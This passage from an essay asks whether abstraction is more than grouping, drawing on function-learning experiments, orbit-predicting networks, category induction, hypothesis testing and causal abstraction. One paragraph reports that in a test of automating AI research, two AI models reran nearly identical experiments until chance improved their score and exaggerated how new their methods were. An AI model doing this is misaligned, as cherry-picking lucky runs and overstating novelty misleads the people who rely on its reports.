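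Of the 71 people who had learned the training cases well enough to be included, 43 were exemplar learners, whose predictions stayed fairly flat outside the range. Only 16 continued the V. The other 12 continued a zigzag, in which the line changes direction every 20 units. The V and the zigzag fit the training cases equally well, but for 140 units of Zebon, the V gives about 98 units of Beros and the zigzag about 10.

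The tendency to look for rules seems fairly consistent across tasks. People who extrapolated by a rule were also more likely to find the rule when sorting pairs of shapes (a correlation of 0.40) and to match objects in pictures by role instead of appearance (0.31). *Learning Introductory Biology* (McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, 2022) found that this tendency also predicts how well students answer biology exam questions that require transfer. In earlier studies of chemistry courses, students who abstracted principles did better than memorisers on transfer questions, but not on retention questions.

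The label "exemplar learner" can be misleading, though, because it describes someone's predictions and not what they were trying to do. When Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 people how they had approached the shapes task, 17 said they had looked for a rule and failed to find one. It's also unclear whether limited memory keeps people from learning the rule. The 2014 study linked rule learning to a larger working memory, but Herzog and Goldwater found no such link using three memory tests.

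### Abstraction over values and over programs

François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, describes a similar division in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. Value-centric abstraction compares things by distance and averages similar ones into prototypes, much as k-means does. For example, someone who has found many beetles can guess whether a new one bites from the prototype it most resembles. Program-centric abstraction looks for structure that is exactly the same in two cases. A programmer who notices that two functions perform the same steps can write one general function to replace both.

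The thermostat and the central bank can be described by the same program, one that measures the error, multiplies it by *k*, and corrects by that amount. The program runs just as well with a *k* of 2.5, which makes the correction overshoot, as with 0.5. A prototype of feedback systems that settle smoothly, however, contains no information about overshooting.

Chollet gives the example of sorting. A neural network can learn to sort five numbers, but it needs a huge amount of data, still makes occasional mistakes and has to be retrained to sort ten. A few lines of code can sort a list of any length. Chollet adds that program-centric abstraction can work from as few as two instances, while abstraction by averaging needs many.

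Two examples can also mislead. Suppose (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1) becomes (1, 2). Sorting fits both, but so does counting up from 1 to the length of the list. The counting program also runs on lists of any length, but it turns (9, 5) into (1, 2) instead of (5, 9). Chollet allows for checking a program on a few more examples, which would rule out the counting program.

Chollet uses the distinction to explain how far different systems generalise. A network that learned to land a rocket on the moon by trial and error might need millions of launches, because it can deal only with situations close to those it has seen. People can use physics to work out a course and succeed in one or a few attempts. This advantage is real, but the comparison leaves out the centuries of observation behind the physics.

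Chollet describes the two kinds of abstraction as ends of a spectrum, since a smooth curve can pass through any set of separate points and a program can calculate distances. EXAM falls somewhere in the middle because it combines stored values with a very short program for using them. Chollet wrote that deep learning had almost no ability to produce program-centric abstractions. Newer AI systems have made that judgement out of date, and the role-tracking mechanisms inside language models were already evidence against it.

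### A model that predicts orbits

Astronomy has a famous pair of examples. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

and the same law also covers tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would make the same step from predicting orbits to something like Newton's law.

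They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a sequence. Even for solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. When they gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, its predictions were poor.

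With a larger set of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions of force. They ran it on five samples and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The network had apparently learned separate shortcuts instead of one law.

Vafa and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to explain why predictions alone don't settle this. Loosely, if any function could have produced the data, no learning method is better than any other on average at predicting unseen cases. A method that does well must therefore favour some functions over others before it sees the data, a preference called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues tested the network's inductive bias by training copies of it on 100 small, artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the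 planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

This is weaker support for the view that grouping is not enough than it first appears. The researchers had deliberately chosen test cases close to the training examples for the formula search, and the network failed on these. So it mostly failed at answering a new question, not at extrapolating to new values. It also gave similar answers for different states, which suggests that it had grouped the cases badly.

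The comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force by averaging the two most similar stored cases. The same formula search recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples. With the right representation, stored cases were good enough within the range of the examples, but they would not have been outside it. If a planet came twice as close to its sun as any in the examples, the force would be four times the strongest one stored for those masses, and no average of those forces could be that large. The formula that the search found would still give the right answer.

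Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello, using networks that had learned to predict legal moves. When adapted to new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. That grouping is ideal for predicting legal moves, but it loses information needed for other tasks. The original training still helped a lot. On one new task, reporting which colour had more pieces, a Transformer with that training was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one without it.

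Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, which started at random. The network therefore had to learn which points in space were close together, and it never fully did. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from the trained vectors, they got only a blurred map, in which a circular orbit appeared as four clouds.

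They instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. The reason is that, over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec r$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and *M* is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that receives only the last two positions therefore needs something like the force to predict the next one.

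With two positions, a linear readout accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in the force. With 100 positions it accounted for about 90 percent, but the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse could now be read out almost perfectly. The first network's representation was closer to Newton's law of force, and the second's was closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. The second network also predicted better over long periods, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, even though its representation was further from Newton's law.

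The result depends on the researchers' built-in assumption that only the last two positions matter. It also helps that every sun in their data had the same mass. In the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to determine the third. As with the digit network in the last section, a readout shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it in a general way.

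Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that uses Newton's law would cope better with cases far outside its training data, but this is still speculation. One could test it with a comet that passes the sun once and never returns. A network that only fits ellipses could not fit that path, but the comet follows the same force law as a planet.

### Extrapolation as a test of abstraction

Requirement (a) is that an abstraction must extend beyond the cases seen. If this means accurate extrapolation, many people fail to meet it. Only 16 of the 71 people in the Mars task continued the V, and most people who learned the quadratic were far from the correct answer at its ends. Yet they still seem to have learned something general about the curve. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* (2014) similarly suggests that someone who can't reproduce a function exactly may still understand it.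 The spacing of the examples may also affect what people learn. Some studies suggest that closely spaced examples help people find a rule and sparse ones encourage memorising, but DeLosh and colleagues found no such effect when they compared 8, 20 and 50 different doses.

As with Goodman's curves through the same three points, even a perfect extrapolator needs an assumption that the examples do not provide. Consider the rule

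$$e_{t+1} = |1-k|\,e_t,$$

where the bars mean that one drops any minus sign. For every *k* up to 1, it gives exactly the same answers as the feedback equation. For a *k* of 1.5 and an error of −10, it gives −5 where the feedback equation gives +5. Someone who has seen only weak corrections might know that a strong push can carry things past the target, but that knowledge comes from elsewhere. In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a 1995 dissertation, Byun found that people tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well.

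The zigzag that some people continued is a real example of a reasonable rule that gives wrong answers. It was as definite as the V and fit the same evidence. Their answers were wrong because the researchers had happened to choose the V. If having an abstraction requires extrapolating correctly, then whether someone has one depends partly on luck.

It makes more sense to ask how far outside the examples a learner's answers stay right than to ask only whether it gives a definite answer. Even a learner that averages stored cases gives a definite answer when *k* is 2.5. Judged by how far its answers stay right, the learner that stores ratios does better than the one that stores errors, and the learner with the equation does best. But the equation has limits too. With a *k* of 2.5 and a starting error of −10, it gives an error of about −577 after ten rounds, which would put the room well below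 absolute zero. The heating would have reached its maximum long before then.

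## Forming new hypotheses from a concept

Requirement (b) of the argument is that an abstraction must suggest new hypotheses, which the examples don't contain and which could turn out false. A learner who has seen only smooth corrections can use the feedback equation to predict growing swings, but somebody first had to think of the equation. Hypotheses differ in how much invention they require, so whether grouping meets the requirement depends on which ones count.

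| What the thinker does | Example with feedback |
|---|---|
| Projects a known property to a new member | Thermostats overshoot when their sensors respond late, so a central bank that relies on old figures may overshoot too |
| Chooses among rules that existing terms can express | The correction might or might not be able to carry the error past zero, and a test with a *k* of 1.5 would decide |
| Invents new terms | An engineer with no word for feedback notices that several machines share a loop, and names it |

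### Projecting a property to a new member

The bird example contained a simple hypothesis, that an unfamiliar flying animal lays eggs. A group with a summary therefore meets the weakest version of requirement (b).

Psychologists call this kind of inference category-based induction. They tell people that certain animals have an unfamiliar property and ask how likely other animals are to have it. In 1990 Daniel Osherson, Edward Smith and colleagues explained the answers with two quantities. One is how similar the animals known to have the property are to the new ones. The other is coverage, or how well the known animals represent the smallest category that includes every animal in the question. Coverage is the average of each category member's similarity to the known animal most like it.

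Suppose a category contains hippos, rhinos, hamsters and mice. The similarity is 0.8 between the two large animals and between the two small ones, 0.2 between a large animal and a small one, and 1 between an animal and itself. If hippos and rhinos have the property, coverage is (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4, or 0.6. If hippos and hamsters have it, coverage is (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8)/4, or 0.9. People also find varied examples like hippos and hamsters better evidence about all mammals than similar ones like hippos and rhinos. The model also predicts a mistake many people make. They are more willing to generalize a property from robins to all birds than from robins to ostriches, although ostriches are birds, because robins are typical birds but not much like ostriches.

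But a single measure of similarity isn't enough to explain which properties people generalize from one animal to another. In 1994, Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein found that people generalized anatomical properties mainly between biologically related animals, and behavioural properties mainly between animals that live in similar ways. For example, a bear is a good basis for guessing what a whale's heart is like, but not how a whale swims.

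Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this into a general model in 2009. Their learner considers every set of species *f* that might have the property. A structure *S*, such as a family tree, determines how probable each set is in advance. After some observations *D*, the learner drops the sets that conflict with them and calculates

$$P(y \text{ has it} \mid D) = \frac{\sum_{f \text{ fits } D,\; y \in f} P(f \mid S)}{\sum_{f \text{ fits } D} P(f \mid S)},$$

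which is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to sets containing the new species *y*.

Kemp and Tenenbaum represented anatomical and genetic relationships with a tree, in which close relatives usually share traits. For disease, they used a food web, in which predators catch diseases from their prey. Hypotheses about the same animals therefore depend on the property. A gene found in salmon is likely to be found in trout, while a disease found in salmon may spread to the bears that eat them. In the experiments that Kemp and Tenenbaum modelled, the tree better matched people's judgements about genes, and the food web better matched their judgements about disease.

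The food web also has a direction. Suppose salmon and bears each have a 0.1 chance of getting a disease from some outside source, and infected salmon give it to bears with probability 0.5. If salmon have the disease, the probability that bears have it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. If bears have it, the probability that salmon have it is only 0.38, because the bears may have caught it elsewhere. The distance between salmon and bears and their membership in the same group are the same in both directions, so neither can explain this difference by itself.

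This is a limited problem for the view that abstraction is only grouping. A defender could say that the learner has several groupings and knows when to use each, and that the arrows in the food web are a small addition. Kemp and Tenenbaum chose both structures themselves, but in 2008 they also published a program that picks a suitable form from data. It arranged animals in a tree, colours in a ring and US Supreme Court judges along a line. The program could choose only among forms that its rules for building graphs allowed, so Kemp and Tenenbaum had still determined which forms were possible.

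### What one marble can show

Learners can also work out for themselves what to expect of a new group. Kemp, Amy Perfors and Tenenbaum explained how in 2007, using an example that goes back to Goodman. Someone draws ten marbles from each of several bags and finds that some bags are all black and others all white. If the first marble from the next bag is green, the person expects the whole bag to be green, even though none of the earlier marbles were.

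In the model, *β* is a colour's share of all marbles and *α* measures how mixed the individual bags are. A small *α* means that most bags have a single colour, and a large *α* means that every bag resembles the overall mix. After one marble of a colour from a new bag, the probability that the next one matches is

$$\frac{\alpha\beta + 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

For a colour so rare that *β* is almost zero, such as green, this is about 0.91 if *α* is 0.1 and 0.09 if *α* is 10.

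The learner can estimate *α* from the earlier bags. If black and white are equally common overall, the probability that ten marbles from one bag all match is about 0.87 when *α* is 0.1 and about 0.02 when *α* is 10. Each single-colour bag therefore favours 0.1 over 10 by about 40 to 1, and two such bags by about 1,600 to 1.

Goodman called a belief of this kind an overhypothesis, because it is about bags rather than particular marbles. It doesn't solve his grue problem, since every bag of green marbles so far has also been a bag of grue ones. Small children seem to learn overhypotheses too. In 2002 Linda Smith and colleagues reported teaching 17-month-olds the names of four invented kinds of object, each kind with its own shape. When the children later heard a new name for a new object, they applied it to other things of the same shape.

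This is among the best evidence for the view that grouping is already abstraction. The learner needs only groups and statistics about them to form a conjecture about a colour it has never seen. But it must already be able to describe the world in terms of colours and bags.

### Testing a rule

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They could propose other triples, and he would say whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but people tended to guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers rising by two, and then test it with triples like 8, 10, 12. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of the 29 participants announced the right rule on their first try, though 21 eventually found it.

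The narrow guess, consecutive even numbers, was reasonable. Among triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, 48 fit that rule and 161,700 fit the broad one, increasing numbers. If Wason had picked a triple at random from those that fitted his rule, 2, 4, 6 would have been over 3,000 times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one. The problem was how people tested the guess. Both rules allow 8, 10, 12, so a "yes" gives no reason to prefer either, whereas a "yes" to 1, 2, 3 eliminates the narrow rule. People who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 triples that conflicted with their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong.

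In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that testing a triple one expects to fit isn't always a mistake, though psychologists had long treated it as confirmation bias. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "consecutive even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a "no". Such tests can expose a wrong guess unless every triple that fits the guess also fits the real rule, as in Wason's task.

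*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses a verbal version of the task, partly because descriptions of the original are probably in language models' training data. A model might start with a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, all vertebrates, when the hidden category is "animal". It proposes three more things at a time and is told whether they all belong. A model that guesses "vertebrate" and proposes only vertebrates will get "yes" every time. In 100 such games of up to 20 turns each, the best of 12 models found the category 75 percent of the time. Models that more often tested things outside their current guess did much better.

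That is only a correlation, since a more capable model might both choose better tests and succeed for other reasons. Jhaveri and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the instructions. They gave models number rules to discover, and in some runs told them to propose a triple opposite in some respect to the last one, or to look for two complementary rules at once. Among the six models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. However, looking for two rules made three of the five models without such reasoning worse. Switching reasoning on also helped the same model even though it went on to test its own guesses less severely, so good tests are only part of the explanation. (Both studies used models that are older than today's best, so the success rates are out of date.)

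Some failures came from the guesses themselves. When GPT-5.2-Chat, the best model in *FALSIFYBENCH*, lost a game, it had nearly always considered a rule about spelling at some point, such as that all the words start with the same letter. It had a huge number of possible rules available, including the right one, since every model had "animal" in its vocabulary, but it searched among the wrong ones. *Beyond Fixed Representations* points out that Bayesian inference usually has the same limitation, because it compares hypotheses in a space that somebody has already specified.

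### Conjecturing something nobody has seen

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a name for reasoning that goes from a puzzling fact to a possible explanation: abduction. In his account, it goes like this:

1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be expected.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers spent decades looking for this planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time.

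All three explanations fit Peirce's pattern. But the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses used only terms astronomers already had, such as "planet," "mass" and "distance," while Einstein had to describe gravity in terms that Newton's theory did not contain. The success of the Neptune hypothesis also shows that a hypothesis can be very valuable without new vocabulary.

Peirce held that abduction is "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the hypothesis, A, already appears in step 2 of the abductive argument, so the thinker must have had the idea before the argument started. That seems right. Abduction explains why a hypothesis deserves a test, but not how Einstein came to think of curved space and time.

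### Whether anyone can learn a really new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a really new concept at all. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to confirm a hypothesis about what it means.
2. To confirm a hypothesis, a learner must first be able to represent it.
3. If a concept is not definable in terms of the learner's existing concepts, the learner cannot represent a hypothesis about its meaning.
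4. So nobody can learn a concept that they couldn't already define.

Fodor also thought that most concepts expressed by single words, including "doorknob", have no such definition. He concluded that they are innate or that people acquire them by some process other than rational learning.

The psychologist Susan Carey replied that learners can build a structure first and learn what its parts mean later, a process she called bootstrapping. Her main example is counting. Young children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as little more than a rhyme, with the words as placeholders. They gradually connect the first few words with sets of one, two and three things. Then they notice that moving to the next word corresponds to adding one more thing, which gives the later words meaning.

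The philosopher Ned Block described something similar from his first physics course. He learned how "force", "mass" and "acceleration" were related and how to get the right numbers out of them, without ever learning definitions in words he already knew. Even someone who barely understands these terms can learn a lot about them from an equation like *F* = *ma*. For example, if the force stays the same and the mass increases, the acceleration has to fall. A student who thinks of mass as the space a thing takes up can then revise that concept until it fits the equation. Carey doesn't count this as a full case of bootstrapping, but it shows how a structure can limit what its terms might mean.

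Georges Rey objected in 2014 that this is circular. To notice that the list of number words and the sizes of sets work the same way, a child must already be able to represent what they have in common, so there is nothing left to learn.

Another reply starts from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that people are born with a sense of which colours are alike. If we picture colours as a space with similar ones close together, a child who hears "yellow" only has to find the right region, without first representing what yellow things have in common. Clatterbuck and Gentry accept that this avoids the circle, but they argue that Fodor's problem comes back in another form. If concepts can only be simple regions of a fixed space, experience can't produce a concept that has no such region. They therefore look to machine learning methods that change the space itself.

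Rumelhart's network of plants and animals is a fairly clear example, because training changed its space until the trees lay close together. Before the network began to treat trees alike, nothing in it represented the hypothesis that they belong together, so if this counts as learning, step 1 is false. A defender of Fodor could deny that adjusting connections is learning in the rational sense. But new concepts could still come from experience, and the argument about grouping requires only that possibility.

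### What a new term has to do

*Beyond Fixed Representations*, published in July 2026, applies the problem to AI, arguing that current systems search very well within a vocabulary that people supplied but rarely decide by themselves when to expand it. The paper defines a new term as useful if it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition, and also makes it possible to solve some problems that the system could not solve before.

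Suppose that describing one feedback system in basic terms takes 30 symbols. Defining "feedback" takes 40, and afterwards each description takes 5. Including the definition, the new word lengthens the description of a single system from 30 symbols to 45, but shortens the descriptions of ten systems from 300 to 90.

For the other condition, suppose a program searches for a solution by trying every combination of 10 basic symbols, and the shortest solution is 12 symbols long. There are 10<sup>12</sup>, or a trillion, combinations of that length. If one new symbol stands for six consecutive symbols in the solution, the program has 11 symbols to choose from, but the solution is 7 symbols long. There are 11<sup>7</sup>, or about 19 million, combinations of that length, which a computer can try quickly.

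The new symbol in this example is just an abbreviation. The same solution could be written without it, so by Fodor's standard it adds nothing new. DreamCoder, a program discussed in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, works similarly. It solves a batch of programming problems, stores recurring pieces of code as new functions, and uses these on later problems. Clatterbuck and Gentry would call this modest concept learning, as opposed to radical learning, which increases what a thinker can express.

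Modest learning is probably enough for requirement (b). A thinker with a limited lifetime cannot use a hypothesis that would take a trillion attempts to find, even if it is expressible in principle. *Beyond Fixed Representations* sets a higher standard than DreamCoder meets, since DreamCoder works on problems that people chose and scored. For example, it asks whether a model that had never encountered mathematics would form the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, and keep it for later use.

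Keeping the right concepts is a separate problem, which *Beyond Fixed Representations* calls the verifier gap. A checker can accept or reject a proof quickly, but a drug may need years of trials. A new concept may not have a test yet, because people can ask the questions that would make it valuable only once they have the concept. Entropy, for example, did not become important by scoring well on an existing measure.

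### A proof and a training method

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the links. This method fails if a few constraints have to be violated, because nobody knows in advance which ones. Khot conjectured that it can then be extremely hard even to distinguish games in which almost all constraints can be satisfied together from games in which almost none can.

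According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof and many others came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some crazy recursive construction". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that reading a few symbols at random usually reveals a fault. Moshkovitz noted that the new code was neither the long code nor the short code used in earlier work in the field.

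Another proof on Aaronson's list gives a method for multiplying matrices that is faster than any earlier one and takes a completely different approach. A third settles a question that Aaronson helped pose in 2007, with the opposite answer to the one most researchers expected. So the results can't all have come from following the field's existing guesses.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* puts systems that search for proofs with the help of a checker on the second-lowest of its four levels of autonomy, where the vocabulary stays fixed. The new code fits badly there, because the system seems to have introduced a concept that nobody gave it. The concept is definable in Lean, the formal language in which a computer checked the proof, but so is practically every concept in modern mathematics. If being definable in Lean meant that a concept wasn't new, matrices wouldn't have been new when they were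 invented. It is less clear whether the concept meets the compression condition, since that depends on whether other proofs turn out to need it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a much less impressive result. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a way of training language models. The testers compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after the testers adjusted for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were.

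This test measures the ability to carry out an idea as well as the ability to form hypotheses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in training but still did not match it, which suggests that carrying it out was difficult too. The test also covers only one invention, and the system that proved the Unique Games Conjecture did not take part.

The difference in feedback may explain much of the gap. A proof checker finds any mistake in a proof, and a system can easily try again. In Epoch AI's test, each attempt took expensive computing time and the score depended partly on luck, so a useless idea could look like a good one. The models made this worse by choosing the lucky runs. Wason's participants had a reliable judge and still chose tests they learned little from, but repeating an experiment to get a better score is worse because it makes the evidence misleading.

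In both cases people had also chosen the question. Khot had proposed the Unique Games Conjecture without being able to prove it, and other researchers spent more than twenty years working out what would follow if it were true. The OpenAI system invented a new code to prove the conjecture, but it didn't have to come up with the conjecture or work out why it would matter.

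## Working out consequences and the effects of changes

Requirement (c) is that whoever has an abstraction can use it to work out what follows. A group with a summary already partly meets this requirement, since someone who sees an unfamiliar animal fly can expect it to lay eggs. But the same summary led to the wrong answer when someone clipped the animals' wings. Several researchers have turned this difference into a test, under which a grouping is an abstraction only if reasoning with the groups gives the same answers as reasoning with all the details.

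### Observing and intervening

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and chance. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines model cholesterol and heart disease with invented probabilities. Cholesterol comes in two forms: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their model, 20 percent of people have high HDL, but only about 7 percent of people with heart disease do. Learning that someone has heart disease is therefore evidence that their HDL is low. But if a poison gave everybody heart disease, 20 percent would still have high HDL, because heart disease doesn't affect HDL in this model.

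### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which seems a natural way to group two forms of the same substance. For simplicity, suppose a person's risk of heart disease is LDL minus HDL, and the person starts with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 80.

| Change | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40 |
| A diet raises LDL by 20 | 140 | 80 | 220 | 60 |
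| A diet raises HDL by 20 | 120 | 100 | 220 | 20 |

Both diets raise total cholesterol to 220, but one increases the risk by half and the other halves it. So raising total cholesterol to 220 has no single effect on the risk.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example of this problem. Total cholesterol once seemed to be an important cause of heart disease, but diet experiments gave conflicting results. Some found that raising total cholesterol made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite.

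In Spirtes and Scheines's model, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. About 61 percent of people with a medium total have heart disease. But setting somebody's total to medium gives them an 80 percent chance of heart disease if LDL is the high one and a 10 percent chance if HDL is. A randomised trial would measure only the effect of whichever drug or diet the researchers used, so its results would not show that another way of reaching the same total has a different effect. Spirtes and Scheines think that reporting the whole range would be more informative, and that "can't tell" is at least not misleading.

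They also give a version in which the probability of heart disease is 10, 30 or 80 percent for a low, medium or high total, whichever form the cholesterol takes, so the total has one definite effect on heart disease. But high HDL also causes another disease in this model, with a probability of 90 percent compared with 20 percent for low HDL, so setting the total to medium still has no definite effect on that disease. A grouping can therefore be good enough for one question, such as how the total affects heart disease, but not for another.

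Knowing that a system has negative feedback is enough to predict which way it will push after a disturbance, but not whether it will settle. For example, a heating system with negative feedback settles when its correction strength *k* is 0.5 but not when *k* is 2.5.

### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein and colleagues state the general condition. Let *τ* be the function that summarises the detailed variables, as addition does for cholesterol, and let *ω* translate each change to the details into a change to the groups. The group-level model is consistent with the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention *i*,

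$$\tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{group}}^{\,do(\omega(i))},$$

where *P* is the probability distribution over outcomes and *do*(*i*) means that someone has carried out the intervention. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain this as two routes that must end at the same place:

- Make the change in the detailed model, work out what happens, and summarise the result.
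- Summarise the change, then work out what happens using only the group-level model.

Total cholesterol fails because the detailed route gives a risk of 60 for one diet and 20 for the other, while the group-level route starts from a total of 220 for both and so can give only one risk.

Averages are sometimes enough to work out the effects of a change. Suppose two radiators heat two adjoining rooms. Each notch on one radiator warms its own room by 3 degrees and the other room by 1, while each notch on the other radiator warms both rooms by 2. A notch on either radiator adds 4 degrees in total, which raises the average temperature by 2. Someone can therefore work out the average temperature from the average setting without knowing the individual settings. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this works in linear models of this kind whenever every cause has the same total effect. If one radiator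 were weaker, the effect of changing the average setting would depend on which radiator was adjusted, which is the same problem that total cholesterol has.

The condition can also justify ignoring time. A thermostat with a *k* of 0.5 moves the room's temperature halfway to the setting in each round, so the room ends up at the setting wherever it starts. One equation, "final temperature equals setting", can then replace the sequence of temperatures and still predict the final temperature when someone turns the dial to 22. With a *k* of 2.5, the temperature doesn't settle, so the equation doesn't apply. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear processes that settle, provided that outside disturbances are constant and each intervention stays in force.

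### Which changes count

Whether a grouping supports correct predictions depends on which changes someone might make. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. Given which advertisements run, everyone in a group has the same probability of voting for the proposal. A model that keeps only each group's vote total and the winner correctly predicts the effects of running the advertisements. But bribing the third voter has no clear counterpart in that model, because the bribe doesn't set the group's total to any particular number.

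Allowing too few changes makes the test too easy. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one system, and the only allowed change is to move the switch. In a second system, the switch and lamp are not connected, and the only allowed change is to set both at once, either both on or both off. Lamp and switch match after every allowed change, so each system counts as an abstraction of the other by the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues, even though only the first contains a causal link. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) has a similar example, in which a group-level model passes despite having lost a causal relationship.

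Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to let the summary determine how changes translate. Here the summary leaves everything as it was, so "move the switch" has to translate to "move the switch", and in the unconnected system the lamp will not follow. Their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also requires the summary to divide the detailed variables into sets that do not overlap, each of which becomes one group-level variable. (It can leave some detailed variables out.)

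This is a middle position on whether grouping is abstraction. An abstraction is still a partition, as Yu and colleagues hold, but most partitions fail the test. The test applies to the grouping, not the thinker. The temperature of a gas summarises its molecules well enough to predict the effect of heating it, even if nobody knows how to make the prediction. Meeting requirement (c) takes both a suitable grouping and the ability to reason with it.

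*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that if a model's own notion of intervention decides which actions count as interventions, no experiment can show that a causal model that fits the observations is wrong. For example, one could defend total cholesterol as a causal variable by ruling that only diets that raise LDL intervene on it. A diet that raised HDL and reduced the risk would then not count as an intervention, so it could not be evidence against the model. The paper also proves that several appealing requirements for matching actions to interventions jointly lead to this circularity, so avoiding it means giving up at least one of them.

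Another option is to keep a grouping whose members have different effects and track the resulting uncertainty. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a data scientist who sorts three insurance plans into "cheap" and "expensive". One cheap plan leads to an approved claim 90 percent of the time and the other only 10 percent, so giving someone a cheap plan has no single effect. Xia and Bareinboim instead treat it as giving them one of the cheap plans at random, in the proportions the insurance company sells them. At the more reputable of two companies, 80 percent of the cheap plans sold are the better one, so the chance of approval is 74 percent. At the other company the proportions are reversed and the chance is 26 percent. These figures are useful to a customer whose plan is drawn from the company's usual mix, but they would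 be wrong if the company changed that mix.

### Merging states when planning

A planner has to predict the effects of its own actions, so there is a parallel condition for planning. Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *P*(*t* | *s*, *a*) the probability that this leads to state *t*. A planner can safely merge states *s* and *s*′ if, for every action *a* and every group of states *G*,

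$$R(s,a) = R(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t \in G} P(t \mid s, a) = \sum_{t \in G} P(t \mid s', a).$$

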